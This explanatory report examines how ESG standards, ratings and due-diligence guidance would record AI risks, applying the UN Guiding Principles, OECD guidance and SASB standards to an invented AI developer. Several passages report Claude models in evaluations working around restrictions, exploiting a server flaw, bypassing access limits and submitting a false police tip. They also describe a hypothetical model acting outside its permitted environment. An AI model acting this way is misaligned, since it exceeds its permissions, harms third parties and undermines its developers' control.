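# How ESG standards and ratings treat AI governance risk

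## ESG standards, ratings and the AI risks they might record

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing means judging a company partly by matters that its financial accounts barely show, such as its emissions, accident record, handling of customers' data and board independence. Some investors do this because they expect these matters to cause losses later. Others do not want to own a company that does serious harm, even if it is profitable. Many funds mix the two motives, which causes much of the confusion in the field.

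*New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026), citing the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. That figure counts companies that mention a risk, and doesn't show which risks they mean or how seriously they take them. The article also cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 1,000 companies, which found that 48% disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of the companies with a strategy, 76% reported oversight by management, but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them, and 68% did not adequately assess the wider effects of their AI on society. Investors who want to compare companies need firmer evidence than the companies' own statements of principle.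 They can already use ESG standards and ratings, though most of these predate general-purpose AI models.

### Four kinds of instrument

Conduct norms set out how companies ought to behave. The two that matter most here are the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments agree among themselves. Companies use them to design their human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting their harms to people's rights. Investors and rating firms also use them to judge misconduct, though neither text yields a grade.

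A disclosure standard is a set of rules or metrics for what a company should report. The best known to investors are the SASB standards, named after the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which dates from 2011. They cover 77 industries, each with its own topics and metrics, so that an investor can compare one software company with another. According to ESG Today's *ISSB Kicks Off Update of Sector-Focused SASB Sustainability Reporting Standards*, the IFRS Foundation, the body behind international accounting standards, absorbed SASB in 2022 and placed its work under a new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The IFRS Foundation's *Introduction to ISSB and IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards* describes the ISSB's purpose as giving capital market participants the right information for economic and investment decisions. The ISSB issued its general standard, IFRS S1,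 in June 2023. Companies that apply it must consider whether the SASB standards for their industry apply to them. Many other companies also use the SASB standards voluntarily.

In the EU, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires certain companies to report under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The European Commission adopts these standards after taking advice from EFRAG, a non-profit association. A simplification law of 2026 reduced the number of companies in scope, and EFRAG's draft of the revised standards cut the mandatory datapoints by 61%. The Commission made some changes of its own and adopted the revised standards on 3 July in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the Council had objected when the scrutiny period ended on 4 September, according to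 Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026), and XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the revised standards are now law. Companies must use them from financial year 2027 and may use them for 2026. EFRAG counts civil society and society at large among the users of the data, alongside investors. This is a much wider readership than the ISSB's, which partly explains why the two bodies ask companies for different things.

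A separate EU law, the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), governs what fund managers publish about the sustainability of their products. Under the revised ESRS, a firm that manages investments for clients may leave those investments out of its own sustainability statement, partly because the SFDR already covers them.

An ESG rating is a grade or score, sold to investors, for how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. Two of the large sellers are MSCI, a US index and data company, and ISS, which also advises shareholders on how to vote. Unlike the writers of norms and standards, they are businesses, and their methods are products. The EU's legal framework for ESG ratings applies from 2 July 2026 and aims for transparency, comparability and quality, according to *ESG Ratings Regulation* by the FMA, Austria's financial regulator. The European Securities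 and Markets Authority supervises the providers directly, according to its *ESG Rating Providers*. Providers already in business on 2 January 2025 had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*. The law leaves the content of the methods to the raters, so whether an AI risk counts in a rating remains a commercial decision.

ESG rating firms also sell controversy cases and norms screens, which work differently from ratings. A controversy case records a public allegation that a company caused, contributed to or is linked to harm. A norms screen uses these cases to give a result of pass, watch or fail, based on whether they suggest a breach of global conduct norms.

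### From company report to fund

Suppose a company's security team discovers a breach. Its reporting staff decide whether to include the breach in the annual report and, if so, under which metric. Some months later, an analyst at a rating firm combines the reported figure with the company's published policies to produce a score. An asset manager receives that score in a data feed with thousands of others. The manager's fund may require a minimum rating, exclude companies that fail a norms screen, or follow an index that someone else built from the ratings. The fund then reports on its holdings under the SFDR. Information is condensed at each step, so a page about a security failure may end up changing the score by only a tenth of a point.

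Mondaq's *New EU Regulation on ESG Ratings* explains that the EU's ratings regulation also amends the SFDR, expanding what fund firms and financial advisers must put on their websites if they issue ESG ratings and disclose them to third parties.

Raters can also learn of risks that the company's own report leaves out. Journalists, courts, regulators and campaigners make allegations public, and raters collect them as controversy cases. For AI, this works best when there are victims who know they have been harmed. A worrying test result has no victims, and it stays in the developer's logs until the developer chooses to publish it. A company with a legal duty to report may still be able to withhold such a result, because the revised ESRS let it omit information that could seriously prejudice its commercial position.

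### What counts as material

No company can report everything, so every disclosure regime needs a test of what matters. This test is called materiality, and it has two main versions.

Under the financial materiality test, a matter counts if it could affect the company's own finances or prospects. IFRS S1 applies the test in two steps. In the wording of the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information*, the company first identifies the risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect its cash flows, its access to finance or its cost of capital over the short, medium or long term. It then discloses the material information about them, a requirement that IAS Plus' *IFRS S1* traces to paragraph 17 of the standard. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to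 influence the decisions of investors and lenders. A chatbot company that stores years of private conversations easily meets the financial materiality test, even if nothing has leaked yet, because a leak would bring fines and drive away customers.

Under impact materiality, a matter is material if the company seriously affects people or the environment, whatever the effect on its finances. For example, a vendor's recruitment software might rank older applicants lower. The effect on those applicants is material even though the vendor may never lose money over it, because the applicants don't learn why they heard nothing back, nobody sues, and the employers who bought the software are content with it.

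Under the EU's rule of double materiality, a company reports a matter if it passes either test. The recruitment vendor would have to report its biased rankings. A developer would also have to report that a large country is about to ban its product on security grounds, even if the product has not yet hurt anyone, because the ban threatens its revenue. The revised ESRS keep this rule, as the Irish law firm Beauchamps notes.

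In practice the two tests often agree, since a company that hurts many people usually loses money as a result. They differ for the most severe harms, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. An accident that bankrupts a developer and kills a thousand people has the same effect on the developer's cash flows as one that bankrupts it and kills a million.

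### Sorting AI risks

Six terms cover the AI risks an analyst might look for. Privacy risk is the exposure or improper use of personal data. Bias means that a system treats people worse because of their sex, race, age or a similar trait. Content harm comes from the output itself, such as a chatbot message that encourages self-harm or a fabricated sexual image of a real person. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for purposes such as crime or attack. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society, whatever its cause.

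The last term describes the size of a harm and the others describe its cause, so they overlap. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be both misuse and a catastrophe. Separating the causes is still useful because they differ in ways that matter for recording corporate harm. Privacy, bias and content harms tend to have identifiable victims, and many countries have had data protection and discrimination laws for decades. In cases of misuse, an outsider commits the act, and the developer can dispute its share of the blame. Much of the public evidence on loss of control comes from tests, a few of which have affected real systems.

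### The example company

The frameworks can be compared by applying each one to the same four events at an invented company, a listed developer of a general-purpose AI model. The company is assumed to fall within the scope of every framework, so any difference in the results comes from the frameworks themselves.

| Event | What happens | Kind of risk | Harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | User conversations of 2 million people leak | Privacy | 2 million people lose their privacy |
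| B | The model produces discriminatory hiring decisions | Bias | Applicants lose jobs unfairly |
| C | Outsiders use the model in an attack | Misuse | 200 people suffer serious harm |
| D | The company's own tests show the model acting outside its permitted environment, and researchers warn of far larger harm | Loss of control, with a warning of catastrophic risk | None |

Event A affects ten thousand times as many people as event C, but most people would call C worse. A method that counts the people affected will rank A as worse, while one that weighs the severity of each injury will rank C as worse. Content harm has no event of its own because, like the harms in A and B, it has identifiable victims and has already happened.

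Event D has a close real counterpart. On 9 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes four categories of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

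More public detail is available about one case, from 18 July, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, Claude filled in a form to suggest that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police looked for the tip only after Anthropic notified them in October, and found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

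Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact. It considers them much less severe than the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, and Fortune adds that it is modifying its training.

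The real cases differ from event D in that Anthropic rated them as minor, while the researchers in D's invented company warned of far larger harm. The real cases also do not quite amount to loss of control as defined above, since Anthropic could cut off the access once it knew. Both they and D are better read as warning signs. The telling detail for an ESG analyst is that nearly twelve weeks passed between the false tip and the notice to the police. An outsider who searched the news for allegations during that time would have found nothing about the tip.

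### Four questions for every framework

If an ESG standard has a line for a specific risk, such as data breaches, the company has a place to report it and the analyst knows where to look. A risk without its own line may still fit under a broad heading such as product safety, but whether it is recorded there depends on who interprets the heading, and two analysts can reach different answers from the same facts.

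Whether Event D would be recorded depends entirely on whether potential harm counts or only harm done. This can vary within a single framework. Under the revised ESRS, a company reports on its risks in general, but the European Commission has limited reporting on human rights incidents to "substantiated verified" instances. It would be hard to classify an escape in a test that injured nobody as such an instance.

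Changing the 200 victims in event C to 200,000 tests whether a method continues to respond as the harm grows. Under the UN Guiding Principles the result should change, because they rank harms by severity. A formula like MSCI's averages scores on a fixed scale, which limits how much one topic can lower a company's overall score. Any method with a worst category has the same difficulty, because once an event reaches that category, greater harm can't change the result.

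An ESG rating takes account of an AI risk only if a company's answers about that risk can change its score. A rater may ask about AI oversight and record the reply but give it no weight. Disclosure standards and laws produce no score, so the test for them is whether the company must publish something it could otherwise have kept private. The test for a conduct norm is whether it changes what the company is expected to do about the risk. If none of these tests is met, a methodology document can still name the risk, but a fund that buys on ratings will hold the same shares as before.

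## Assessing AI risk under the UN Guiding Principles

A company applying the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights starts from people's rights and works out how its business could harm them. The Principles contain no list of business topics, on AI or anything else. The 31 Principles fall into three groups: states should protect people from abuse by businesses, businesses should respect human rights, and victims should have access to remedy. Principles 11 to 24, on what businesses should do, matter most to an analyst. Investors also encounter the Principles indirectly, because MSCI screens controversy cases against them and the EU adopted their test of severity for its reporting standards.

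Under Principle 11, every business should respect human rights wherever it operates, even where national law requires less. Principle 12 covers all internationally recognised rights, at a minimum those in the International Bill of Human Rights and the core labour rights of the International Labour Organization. The Bill includes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose Article 3 protects life. The Principles therefore already cover an AI system that could kill people, without any amendment. Enforcement is weak, however. The United Nations commentary distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which national law largely determines, so a company that ignores the Principles may face no penalty.

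### From policy to remedy

A company needs a policy before it looks for harms. Under Principle 16, its most senior leaders should approve a public statement of its commitments and of what it expects from staff and business partners. They should draw on relevant expertise, and the company's internal rules, including those on pay incentives and lobbying, should reflect the commitments. A developer that pays bonuses for early releases but not for safe ones has a problem under Principle 16, even if its public statement sounds good.

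Under Principles 17 and 18, companies should look for actual and potential harms, starting as early as possible in a new activity and continuing while it lasts. They can do this as part of ordinary risk management, provided they consider risks to other people as well as material risks to the company. They should also consult the people who might be harmed. According to the United Nations commentary, companies should make a new assessment when, for example, they launch a product, change a policy or face changes in their operating environment. A developer that assessed its model at release and gave it web access six months later would need to assess it again.

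Principle 19 is about acting on the findings. The company gives someone at the right level responsibility for each impact, along with a budget and oversight. The most detailed instructions for AI come from the OECD (2026), whose *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies a closely aligned process to suppliers of data, computing power and capital, to companies that build and run AI systems, and to companies that use them. Developers should consider, among much else:

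- securing model weights, the files that hold what a model has learned
- red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses
- ways to deactivate a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use
- training a smaller model first, if they are not confident of training a safe one at the planned scale.

Where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important to stop developing and deploying the system until the company can manage the risk. It also wants a strict standard for returning a suspended model to service, and accepts that in extreme cases recovery may be impossible. Anthropic took a modest step of the kind Principle 19 requires when it cut live web access from its internal evaluations after Claude had misbehaved on real websites.

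Tracking under Principle 20 combines indicators with feedback from inside and outside the company. After a data leak, staff can count exposed records and complaints. Event D is harder to track. If this quarter's tests detect the model leaving its permitted environment less often than last quarter's did, the model may have improved, or the tests may have stopped catching the behavior.

Under Principle 21, a company whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally on how it addresses them, in enough detail for outsiders to judge the response. It need not publish anything that would endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. A developer could therefore withhold exactly how its model escaped, but it would struggle to justify not disclosing the escape. The OECD says developers should, where relevant, make public any incidents and attempts to get around safeguards.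 It also suggests that investors who want to know more or want the company to change can request information, file shareholder resolutions and vote against directors. If those fail, they can sell their shares, provided their mandate allows it.

The last step is remedy. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, and under Principle 29 it should offer a complaints procedure that people can use directly. The OECD's forms of remedy include compensation, medical care, apologies and shutting the system down. Event D requires no remedy yet because nobody has been harmed. The company should instead work to prevent and mitigate potential harms like D's.

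### Why severity comes first

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The commentary to Principle 14 defines severity by scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is the gravity of the harm, and scope is its reach, for example the number of people affected. Irremediable character means any limit on restoring those people to their previous position.

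The OECD illustrates each component of severity with an AI system. A system that helps decide the length of prison sentences can cause harm of great scale. Biased recommendations have wide scope if they lead a welfare office to cancel payments to thousands of families. A chatbot that recommends self-harm can cause irreversible harm.

The Principles don't weight the components of severity or give them a common unit. Severity is also relative, so a company compares its own impacts and prioritizes the worst, even if another company would consider it minor.

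Principle 24 does not mention likelihood. Corporate risk registers commonly multiply an event's probability by its cost to the business, so a rare disaster can rank below a frequent nuisance. That may be reasonable when a company is risking its own money, but it is much harder to defend when the company keeps the savings, other people bear the danger, and no later payment could repair the loss. Impacts are therefore best ranked by severity first, with likelihood used to order those of similar severity.

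Later guidance gives likelihood a larger role. The OECD judges an impact's significance by both its severity and its likelihood. The UN Global Compact, the UN's corporate responsibility initiative, recommends the same in its 2026 guide *Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights*. If a system carries one unlikely but very severe risk and another that is likely but milder, the OECD says its developer should monitor both and have processes ready for whichever the developer considers most significant at the time. This relies heavily on the developer's own estimate, and a developer with a product to sell has a reason to underestimate the risk.

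### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

What a company should do about a harm also depends on how it is connected to the harm. Under Principles 13 and 19, a company that causes a harm should stop or prevent it. A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the conduct of others who are responsible. A company that does neither is still directly linked to a harm if a business partner does the harm in connection with the company's products, services or operations. It should then use its leverage, but it need not provide a remedy itself. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, a practitioner guide from a non-profit that advises companies, bases the appropriate action on these two factors, connection and leverage.

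The OECD gives several hypothetical examples. In one, a developer causes harm to its users' privacy by training a generative model on their private data and failing to stop the model from revealing it. In another, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and moods to a warehouse operator with a reported record of union busting, which uses it to find and dismiss organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to be harmful, the product lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. If a university instead obtains the software for a productivity study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller does not contribute to the harm because it had no such warning.

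In the OECD's hypothetical example of direct linkage, a company building a skin cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer mentally from viewing graphic pictures. If the company keeps buying and does nothing to help, it may move from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it.

These cases suggest that a developer's responsibility for misuse depends on what it could have foreseen and which safeguards it built. According to the OECD, an impact is foreseeable if, for example, there are numerous reports of similar AI systems being misused. A developer's defence that it never intended the misuse therefore becomes weaker as more incidents are published.

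### The four events compared

| Event | Company's involvement | Scale | Scope | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | Causes it, if its own safeguards failed | Varies from embarrassment to real danger | 2 million people | Partly: money helps, but the secrets are out |
| B: discriminatory hiring | Contributes if it could foresee the bias and built too few safeguards; otherwise directly linked | Serious: lost income and careers | All affected applicants, number unknown | Largely, if someone can find the applicants |
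| C: attack using the model | Contributes if it could foresee the misuse and built too few safeguards; otherwise directly linked | Very grave | 200 people | Often not |
| D: model acting outside its limits | Would be the cause | Possibly death | Possibly far more people than in C | Not for the dead |

The Principles assign no weights to the components, so they don't determine whether A or C ranks higher, though most assessors would probably put C first. If C had 200,000 victims, there would be little doubt that it ranked higher, and the method sets no limit on how far its severity could rise with the number of victims.

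If the researchers' warning is right, Event D is the worst on scale, scope and prospects for repair, so it can be ranked without weighting those criteria. Principle 24 covers both actual and potential impacts, so the absence of victims doesn't lower D's rank. The wording on delay also supports a high rank, because a company can fix a model before release much more easily than it can recover one that has escaped its control. Based on the text of the Principles alone, D could therefore rank first.

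Without the warning, D would be a test result of unknown importance, much like the incidents that Anthropic rated as minor, and would probably rank last. The ranking could also change if the company follows the OECD and the Global Compact in counting likelihood. Suppose the researchers fear a million deaths. D's expected number of victims would still be higher than C's unless the chance of D were below 1 in 5,000. No one has the data to measure so small a chance for an unprecedented event, so a company that ranked D below C because of likelihood would be relying on a guess.

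The company should still address every impact, including C, even if it puts D first. Principle 24 only sets the order when a company can't address them all at once. If the company contributed to the attack, it should provide remedy to the 200 victims or cooperate in providing it. It doesn't have that responsibility if it was only directly linked to the attack, so its lawyers are likely to spend more time on whether it "contributed" than on the severity test.

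### Which risks the AI guidance lists

An assessor who worked from published lists of AI harms, and never went back to the Principles, could miss event D altogether.

B-Tech, the UN Human Rights Office's project on technology companies, published a taxonomy of generative AI's human rights risks in 2023. It is organised by right:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination
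- property
- privacy
- freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion
- freedom of expression and access to information
- taking part in public affairs
- work and earning a living
- the rights of the child
- culture, art and science.

Events A and B fit easily under privacy and discrimination, and an attack like C belongs under physical and psychological harm. Loss of control and catastrophe have no separate heading, and the closest fit for them is also physical harm.

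The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025, A/HRC/59/53) is an authoritative application of the Principles to AI, but it concerns states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it, and mostly "narrow" systems built for particular tasks. The harms it describes include discrimination in recruitment and credit scoring, intrusive monitoring of workers, interference with elections, and AI's consumption of energy and water. It also draws on the B-Tech taxonomy for its concern that targeted advertising may affect freedom of thought. The Working Group calls for an international set of red lines, naming remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring, all of them uses that people choose. A general-purpose model acting against its developer's wishes is outside that scope,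 although the Working Group notes that the responsibility to respect rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

The UN Global Compact's guide groups potential harms under equity and inclusion, labour rights, privacy and expression, and environmental rights. It covers bias, job losses, surveillance and data centres' water use. It mentions misuse only in passing, in a case study of an unnamed technology company that credits human rights due diligence with fewer misuse incidents. It does not list attacks, loss of control or mass death. That omission is understandable in a short introduction for companies of every kind, but many companies will read nothing further on the subject.

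The OECD guidance does cover mass harm. Its examples of high-risk uses, taken from the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct, begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways AI can lower the barriers to developing weapons. They also include CV-sorting software, so the developer in event B would find it hard to claim that it was unaware of the risk. The OECD groups these examples by use and doesn't assign them to rights, but weapons of this kind clearly threaten the right to life. The examples don't include loss of control, though some of the recommended safeguards would help against it, notably the means of deactivating a system and the use of up-to-date alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue what its developers intend.

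The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic", meaning that each company identifies its own priority risks, including ones the guidance doesn't list, so that the text will not go out of date. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the campaign group OECD Watch welcomes the guidance as a useful resource but is disappointed that the final version does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks. Both sides have a point on catastrophic risk, because an open-ended approach lets a conscientious developer put loss of control at the top of its list but also allows a careless one to leave it out without contradicting the guidance.

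BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* follows the Principles more closely than a checklist would, because assessors identify actual and potential impacts and then judge their severity. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* applies this kind of method to a whole industry. It traces how companies in the chain connect to potential impacts and proposes what each could do to reduce risks and provide remedy. Investors can use it to decide what to ask a model developer and what to ask a cloud provider, but it cannot replace a company's assessment of its own model.

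Developers have published a few assessments of their own products. In 2019 Google released a summary of an assessment it had commissioned of a tool that recognises celebrities in professionally made video. Google offered the tool only to approved media and entertainment companies and let celebrities opt out. The assessors could say who might appear in the footage and who might buy the tool because the product had a narrow purpose, unlike a general-purpose model.

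### Harm without known victims

That difference leads to the objection that due diligence suits a risk like a mine poisoning a river, where an assessor can visit the villages downstream and test the water. The United Nations commentary to Principle 18 describes the aim as understanding "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". Assessors identify who may suffer, consult them and project how the business could harm them. For event D, they can't name the victims, consult everyone alive, or identify the steps that would lead from a model leaving its test environment to mass death.

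The objection is weak as far as it concerns victims. The commentary to Principle 17 defines human rights risks as the company's potential adverse impacts, so an assessment limited to people who have already suffered would be incomplete. The commentary to Principle 18 suggests reasonable alternatives where direct consultation is impossible, such as consulting credible independent experts, and the researchers who gave the warning in event D may well qualify. Everyone holds the right to life, so an assessment does not have to identify potential victims individually. The OECD does not list individual residents when it cites communities whose water a data centre might exhaust.

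A more serious difficulty is that the causal route from a misbehaving model to a catastrophe is partly conjecture, and experts disagree about it. The OECD asks companies assessing misuse to consider circumstances that are known or reasonably foreseeable. A model that explains how to make a pathogen could lead to an outbreak, and that route is foreseeable enough that governments have put biological risks on their lists. But if a company has only a general fear that AI may end badly, Principle 19 gives its staff nothing definite to do.

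Event D is more definite than that, because the company's tests showed a particular model exceeding particular limits. Engineers can work on that step without knowing what would happen afterward. They can restrict the model's access, repeat the tests and delay the release. If they do nothing and the researchers prove right, the duty to provide remedy will be of little use, since the dead cannot receive compensation and the company may no longer exist to pay it.

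## Finding AI risk in the SASB industry standards

Unlike the UN Guiding Principles, the SASB standards give a company a short list of topics, which depends on its industry and includes only matters likely to affect its own finances. According to the ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on Proposed amendments to the SASB Standards* (2025), more than 3,900 organisations in over 80 jurisdictions apply the standards, including about 78% of those in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide. An analyst comparing two AI developers therefore has a fair chance of finding SASB figures for both.

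### From industry to metrics

The analyst starts by finding the company's industry. SASB's own classification, the Sustainable Industry Classification System (SICS), groups companies by shared sustainability risks, whereas many others group them by sources of revenue. The IFRS Foundation's *Understanding the SASB Standards* points users to a look-up tool that matches a listed company's ticker symbol to one primary industry. Each industry has its own standard, with an average of six disclosure topics and 13 metrics. A technical protocol defines each metric. "Activity metrics" show the size of the business, so that an analyst can compare large and small companies.

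SASB's 77 industries do not include AI development. The example company sells access to a general-purpose model, so Software & IT Services suits it best. If it also runs a search engine or a social network, it should look at Internet Media & Services, and if it designs its own chips, at Semiconductors. The IFRS Foundation encourages companies to combine standards like this, and accepts that a business built on an emerging technology may need a custom template with topics from several industries. It also advises companies to consider each business segment's relative risk as well as its size. This is good advice for a large advertising company whose AI laboratory may bring in little revenue but carry most of the risk.

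The company then decides which topics apply to it. The IFRS Foundation describes an industry standard as neither a floor nor a ceiling, so a company can drop a topic that doesn't fit its business and add one that the standard lacks. The guide's last section, "Your company, your call", leaves the choice of standards, topics and metrics to the company.

A company that reports under IFRS S1, the ISSB's general standard, must "refer to and consider the applicability of" the SASB standards, a requirement the ISSB (2025) explains in an educational guide. The company has to look at the SASB topics but may conclude that they don't apply. It must also disclose material sustainability risks for which SASB has no topic. IFRS S1 excludes risks that could not reasonably be expected to affect the company's prospects (ISSB 2023, paragraph 6). An analyst should therefore check the company's SASB index, a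 table of metrics with page references, and then read the risk sections of its annual report for anything the index lacks.

### Topics and metrics in three technology standards

| Topic | Software & IT Services | Internet Media & Services | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | None | None | TC-SC-110a.1, 110a.2 |
| Energy and water use | TC-SI-130a.1 to 130a.3 | TC-IM-130a.1 to 130a.3 | TC-SC-130a.1, 140a.1 |
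| Hazardous waste | None | None | TC-SC-150a.1 |
| Privacy and freedom of expression | TC-SI-220a.1 to 220a.5 | TC-IM-220a.1 to 220a.6 | None |
| Data security | TC-SI-230a.1, 230a.2 | TC-IM-230a.1, 230a.2 | None |
| Workers' health and safety | None | None | TC-SC-320a.1, 320a.2 |
| Recruitment and workforce | TC-SI-330a.1 to 330a.3 | TC-IM-330a.1 to 330a.3 | TC-SC-330a.1 |
| Product life cycle | None | None | TC-SC-410a.1, 410a.2 |
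| Materials sourcing | None | None | TC-SC-440a.1 |
| Intellectual property and competition | TC-SI-520a.1 | TC-IM-520a.1 | TC-SC-520a.1 |
| Systemic risk from technology disruptions | TC-SI-550a.1, 550a.2 | None | None |

In a code such as TC-SI-230a.1, TC stands for the Technology & Communications sector, SI for the software industry and 230a for data security, and the last digit identifies the metric.

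No topic or metric title in these three standards mentions AI or algorithms. The closest reference is in the software standard's industry description, which lists machine learning among new business models, alongside cloud computing and big data analysis. This description defines which companies belong in the industry and requires no disclosure from them. The ISSB's *Software and IT Services* (2022), a draft that reproduced the SASB text, has the same description.

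Some of the metrics still produce information about AI. Under the privacy topic, a company describes its policies on targeted advertising and user privacy. It also counts the users whose information it uses for "secondary purposes", meaning purposes other than the one for which it collected the data. A developer that trains its next model on customers' conversations arguably has to include those customers. The remaining privacy metrics cover losses from legal proceedings, law enforcement requests for user data, and countries where governments monitor, block or censor the product. Internet companies also report government requests to remove content. The freedom of expression metrics all concern government pressure, so they would not cover a chatbot that refuses to discuss an election because its developer trained it to.

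For data security, the company reports the number of breaches, the percentage that involve personal data and the number of users affected, and describes how it finds and addresses weaknesses. The workforce metrics cover work visas, employee engagement and staff diversity, but not how many people work on safety. The metric on intellectual property and competition includes only losses from competition cases, so it leaves out copyright claims by authors whose books were used to train a model.

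Many of these disclosures are brief. For example, the internet company IAC covers its advertising and privacy policies in its index for 2024 with a reference to page 49 of its ESG report, so an analyst has to read that page to judge the quality of the evidence.

### What the software standard means by systemic risk

"Managing Systemic Risks from Technology Disruptions" is about cloud computing, although its title could also suggest the risks of a dangerous AI system. When banks, hospitals and power companies move their computing from their own servers to a few large providers, the risk becomes systemic because a programming error or server failure at one provider can stop work at all the customers that depend on it.

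The topic has two metrics. TC-SI-550a.1 covers performance issues, which are interruptions of more than 10 and up to 30 minutes; service disruptions, which last longer; and total customer downtime, calculated by multiplying the length of each interruption by the number of licences affected. Under TC-SI-550a.2, the company describes the risks that disruptions from technical failures, cyberattacks or natural disasters pose to its business continuity, and what it does about them.

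Both metrics are designed for the risk that the service stops. But a model can help someone plan an attack, or give thousands of employers the same biased advice, while running without interruption. Suppose the example company discovers the misuse in event C and suspends its model for two hours to stop it. With a million licences affected, it reports one service disruption and two million licence-hours of downtime. If it leaves the model running, which is far more dangerous, it reports nothing under this metric.

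A company could use the second metric, which is descriptive, to discuss the risk of having to withdraw a misbehaving model. Investors would learn about lost revenue and perhaps about the company's backup plans. It would be a stretch to read the topic as covering what the model might do to other people before it is withdrawn.

### The content governance project

SASB began work on one kind of harm that AI can cause. In September 2020 its board approved a project on harmful online content and users' freedom of expression in the Internet Media & Services industry. IR Magazine reported that the consultation would also cover user privacy and the mental health of the staff who moderate the worst material. SASB's staff had already drawn up a taxonomy of the issues, but SASB said the taxonomy did not change the standards or evaluate the financial effects on companies.

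By June 2022 the board had a recommended topic with five metrics. IAC (2021) listed several of them in its index for 2021. One was a table of removed content, including the percentage the company found before anyone complained and the percentage it restored on appeal. Others covered total spending on content governance and the company's approach to risks from content and conduct. IAC wrote "Information unavailable" beside the table and the spending figure, and referred to its ethics pages for the approach to risk.

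The board was about to hand its work to the ISSB and, as Accounting Today's *SASB recommends changes in sustainability standards ahead of move to ISSB* reported, had no time for its usual public consultation on a draft, so it passed the recommendations on. The IFRS Foundation's *Content Governance in the Internet Media & Services Industry* still lists the project as "Transitioned to the ISSB" and acknowledges that without such a topic the industry standard "may be incomplete". The ISSB has since amended all 77 standards, but only narrowly, to make them easier to use outside the US, and they still do not include the content governance topic.

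Reviving the old draft would only partly fill the gap for AI. The board designed it for platforms that decide which user-generated content to remove. A count of removed posts would not capture a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm, because no user has posted anything. The metric on managing risks from content and conduct would apply to AI more easily, because a developer could use it to describe its safeguards.

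### The revision since July 2025

SASB last updated its standards comprehensively in 2018. The ISSB began a new round in July 2025, when it proposed to rewrite nine standards, eight for mining, oil, gas and other extractive industries and one for processed foods. The same draft proposed targeted changes to 41 other standards. Comments closed on 30 November 2025. A second draft followed in March 2026, with proposals for three more standards, covering agriculture, meat and dairy, and electricity. The IFRS Foundation reports that the board discussed the responses on the nine rewrites in May 2026 but made no decisions.

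Five of the six technology standards are among the 41 with proposed changes, and hardware is the exception. The changes concern energy and water use for software and internet companies, and energy, water and emissions for chipmakers. Telecommunications companies would see a change to their energy metric, and contract electronics manufacturers would see changes on water and workplace injuries. AI matters to these proposals only because data centres use so much electricity and water. Investors would learn nothing new from them about what a model does.

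The next phase is more promising. The ISSB staff paper *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026) recommends a full review of the six technology standards, including their topics and metrics. It mentions AI several times, citing its widespread adoption, its effects on the workforce and investors' need for better information. It also notes that technology made up 38% of the S&P Global 1200 by market value at the end of April 2026. All 12 board members agreed to the review on 22 July, and the staff will now prepare a draft (ISSB, 2026).

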